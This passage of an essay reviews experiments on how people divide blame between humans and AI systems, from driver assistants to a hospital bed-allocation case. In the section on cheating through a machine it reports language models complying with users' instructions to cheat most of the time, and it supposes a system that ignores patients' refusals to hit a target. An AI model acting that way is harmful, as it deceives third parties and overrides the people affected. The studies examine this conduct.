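Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that an AI made people hold the human *less* responsible, which seems to contradict Nyilasy and colleagues. In their story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches. The driver's AI assistant is either switched off or gives advice, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed with statements about who was responsible.

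When there was a crash, the driver scored 28 points lower with the assistant on than with it off (0.54 standard deviations), and the assistant scored 47 points higher (0.95). The driver still scored 68 points higher than the assistant.

The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI's help with a driver who had none, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Working with an AI could reduce a person's responsibility, but by less than working with another person would. In the bed case, people might blame Dr Lind less for following the system's ranking than for choosing Mr Hale unaided, but more than if a senior colleague had recommended him.

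Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story with 194 people and a warning device that did not use AI. They report that responsibility was no longer shared. The results only partly support this conclusion. The device did not gain any responsibility, but the driver's score still fell by 17 points, though the drop was not statistically significant in their main analysis.

People may also judge an AI that acts alone more harshly. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) describes experiments by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues with Chinese students. The students blamed an AI more than a human for the same decision in the trolley case, but blamed the two equally in the footbridge case. In the shared car, by contrast, a human could be blamed. The students were also judging a deliberate choice about whom to let die, and some may have objected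 to an AI making that choice at all.

People usually hold machines less responsible than humans across many kinds of interaction, according to a review of 162 studies that compared the two directly (Zhou et al., 2025). In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks et al., 2025), participants held a self-driving Tesla more responsible for harm than any other AI in the study, and about as responsible as a chimpanzee.

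### What it means to blame a machine

Someone who blames a car may not think it has done anything morally wrong. Awad and Levine suggest that participants might want the car punished in some way, might be using it to stand for the company that made it, or might blame it only as we blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Participants gave similar scores to the car and the company, which somewhat supports the idea that the car stands for its maker.

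Longin and colleagues' participants called the AI assistant a tool even while giving it responsibility. They also gave it 86 points more responsibility when the driver avoided a crash than when there was one. It would be odd to give the assistant so much more credit than blame if they had regarded it as a moral agent like the driver.

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) concludes from 36 studies that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. People do so more readily when a machine behaves like a human, and the attribution also varies with their age, their culture and the setting, such as a military one. Because direct measures of perceived moral agency are new, however, the review often relies on indirect signs such as blame. These signs could mislead if people can blame a machine as they blame a fire, without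 seeing it as a moral agent. Human-like features also do not always have the same effect. Longin and colleagues found that people assigned no more responsibility to an assistant with a voice than to one that only vibrated.

In *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, Noh (2025) concludes from a meta-analysis of such experiments that people treat some AI systems as moral agents without thinking that they are conscious or have free will. People also assign some of the responsibility to users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they do not think those groups acted wrongly. Noh argues that this fits a view like Floridi and Sanders's, on which a system can be a moral agent without a mind.

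### Cheating through a machine

If people expect a machine to take some of the blame, they may behave worse when they use one. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine than when they act themselves. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, whatever the die showed. The true total was 35, so always reporting sixes earned an extra 25 cents.

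In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the program.

| How participants reported the rolls | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter each result | About 95% |
| Program with rules | State which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Program that learned from examples | Choose honest, partly inflated or fully inflated examples | About 50% |
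| Program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. The researchers preregistered both studies. They think vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to tell the machine to lie. The explanation is plausible, though questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear pattern.

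The 15% figure depends partly on a strict definition of honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so choosing the next setting counted as partial cheating. But the findings also held when the researchers measured how much people inflated their results.

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and humans 85.0%. Humans and machines differed much more in how often they obeyed. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while language models from 2023 and 2024 complied about 60% to 95% of the time. An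 explicit ban on cheating, placed after the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance most. Newer models may behave differently.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when players delegate to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The danger may therefore come less from delegating than from being able to profit by giving vague instructions.

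Giving a vague instruction does little to excuse the person who gives it. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" chooses the goal, can expect inflated reports and keeps the money, so they meet the control and knowledge conditions nearly as well as someone who types in six sixes. A hospital manager who told a system to "maximise the survival rate", suspecting that it would do so by ignoring patients' refusals, would be in a similar position. The manager would also lose a safeguard, because a doctor given the same target might object.

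### Whether common intuitions should decide

Even if an experiment shows that most people would blame Dr Lind, Dr Lind may not deserve blame. The experiment cannot show whether Dr Lind should have asked Mr Hale about ventilation.

How much weight popular opinion deserves depends partly on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the dispute about gaps depends on "metaphysical priority" and not on the technology. One view is that facts about a person come first, and blame is correct only if it fits those facts. Another, which goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, is that our practices of resentment, forgiveness and excuse come first, and that to be responsible is to be a proper target of them. If Strawson is right, and people generally treat AI systems as partly responsible, philosophers who insist that responsibility requires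 consciousness may be describing a practice different from ours.

There are also reasons to listen to ordinary people whichever view is right. Philosophers test their theories against intuitions about cases such as the lorry driver, and their own intuitions are not noticeably steadier than other people's. Rules that most people find absurd are hard to enforce, especially before a jury.

Even on Strawson's view, though, a slider rating captures only part of how people blame. People who blame someone normally listen to that person's explanation and sometimes change their minds, but participants in these experiments heard no explanation. Their ratings can also reflect factors that seem irrelevant to how much blame someone deserves. For example, showing overseers in the drone experiment only one option made them feel less responsible for an unavoidable crash.

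Some apparent biases might be reasonable. In Awad and Levine's cases, participants blamed a machine more for the same error when its partner was another machine. Perhaps they thought that a company that puts no human in the car takes on a greater duty to prevent accidents. To find out, researchers could ask people for their reasons, tell them what each party knew and controlled, and see whether they changed their verdicts. Verdicts that people still held afterwards would be much better evidence about responsibility than first reactions.

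First reactions still help predict whom people will blame. Awad and Levine worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly when a driver and a car both make mistakes. The punitive award in *Benavides v. Tesla* shows that jurors can punish a company even when they assign the driver more of the fault.

The bed case resembles the crashes in which both drivers made errors, because Dr Lind failed to correct the system's ranking. The experiments therefore suggest that people would blame Dr Lind more than the system. Investigators who knew of this tendency could examine the company's design and the hospital's record-keeping before questioning Dr Lind, so that they did not end the inquiry too soon after finding an obvious human mistake.
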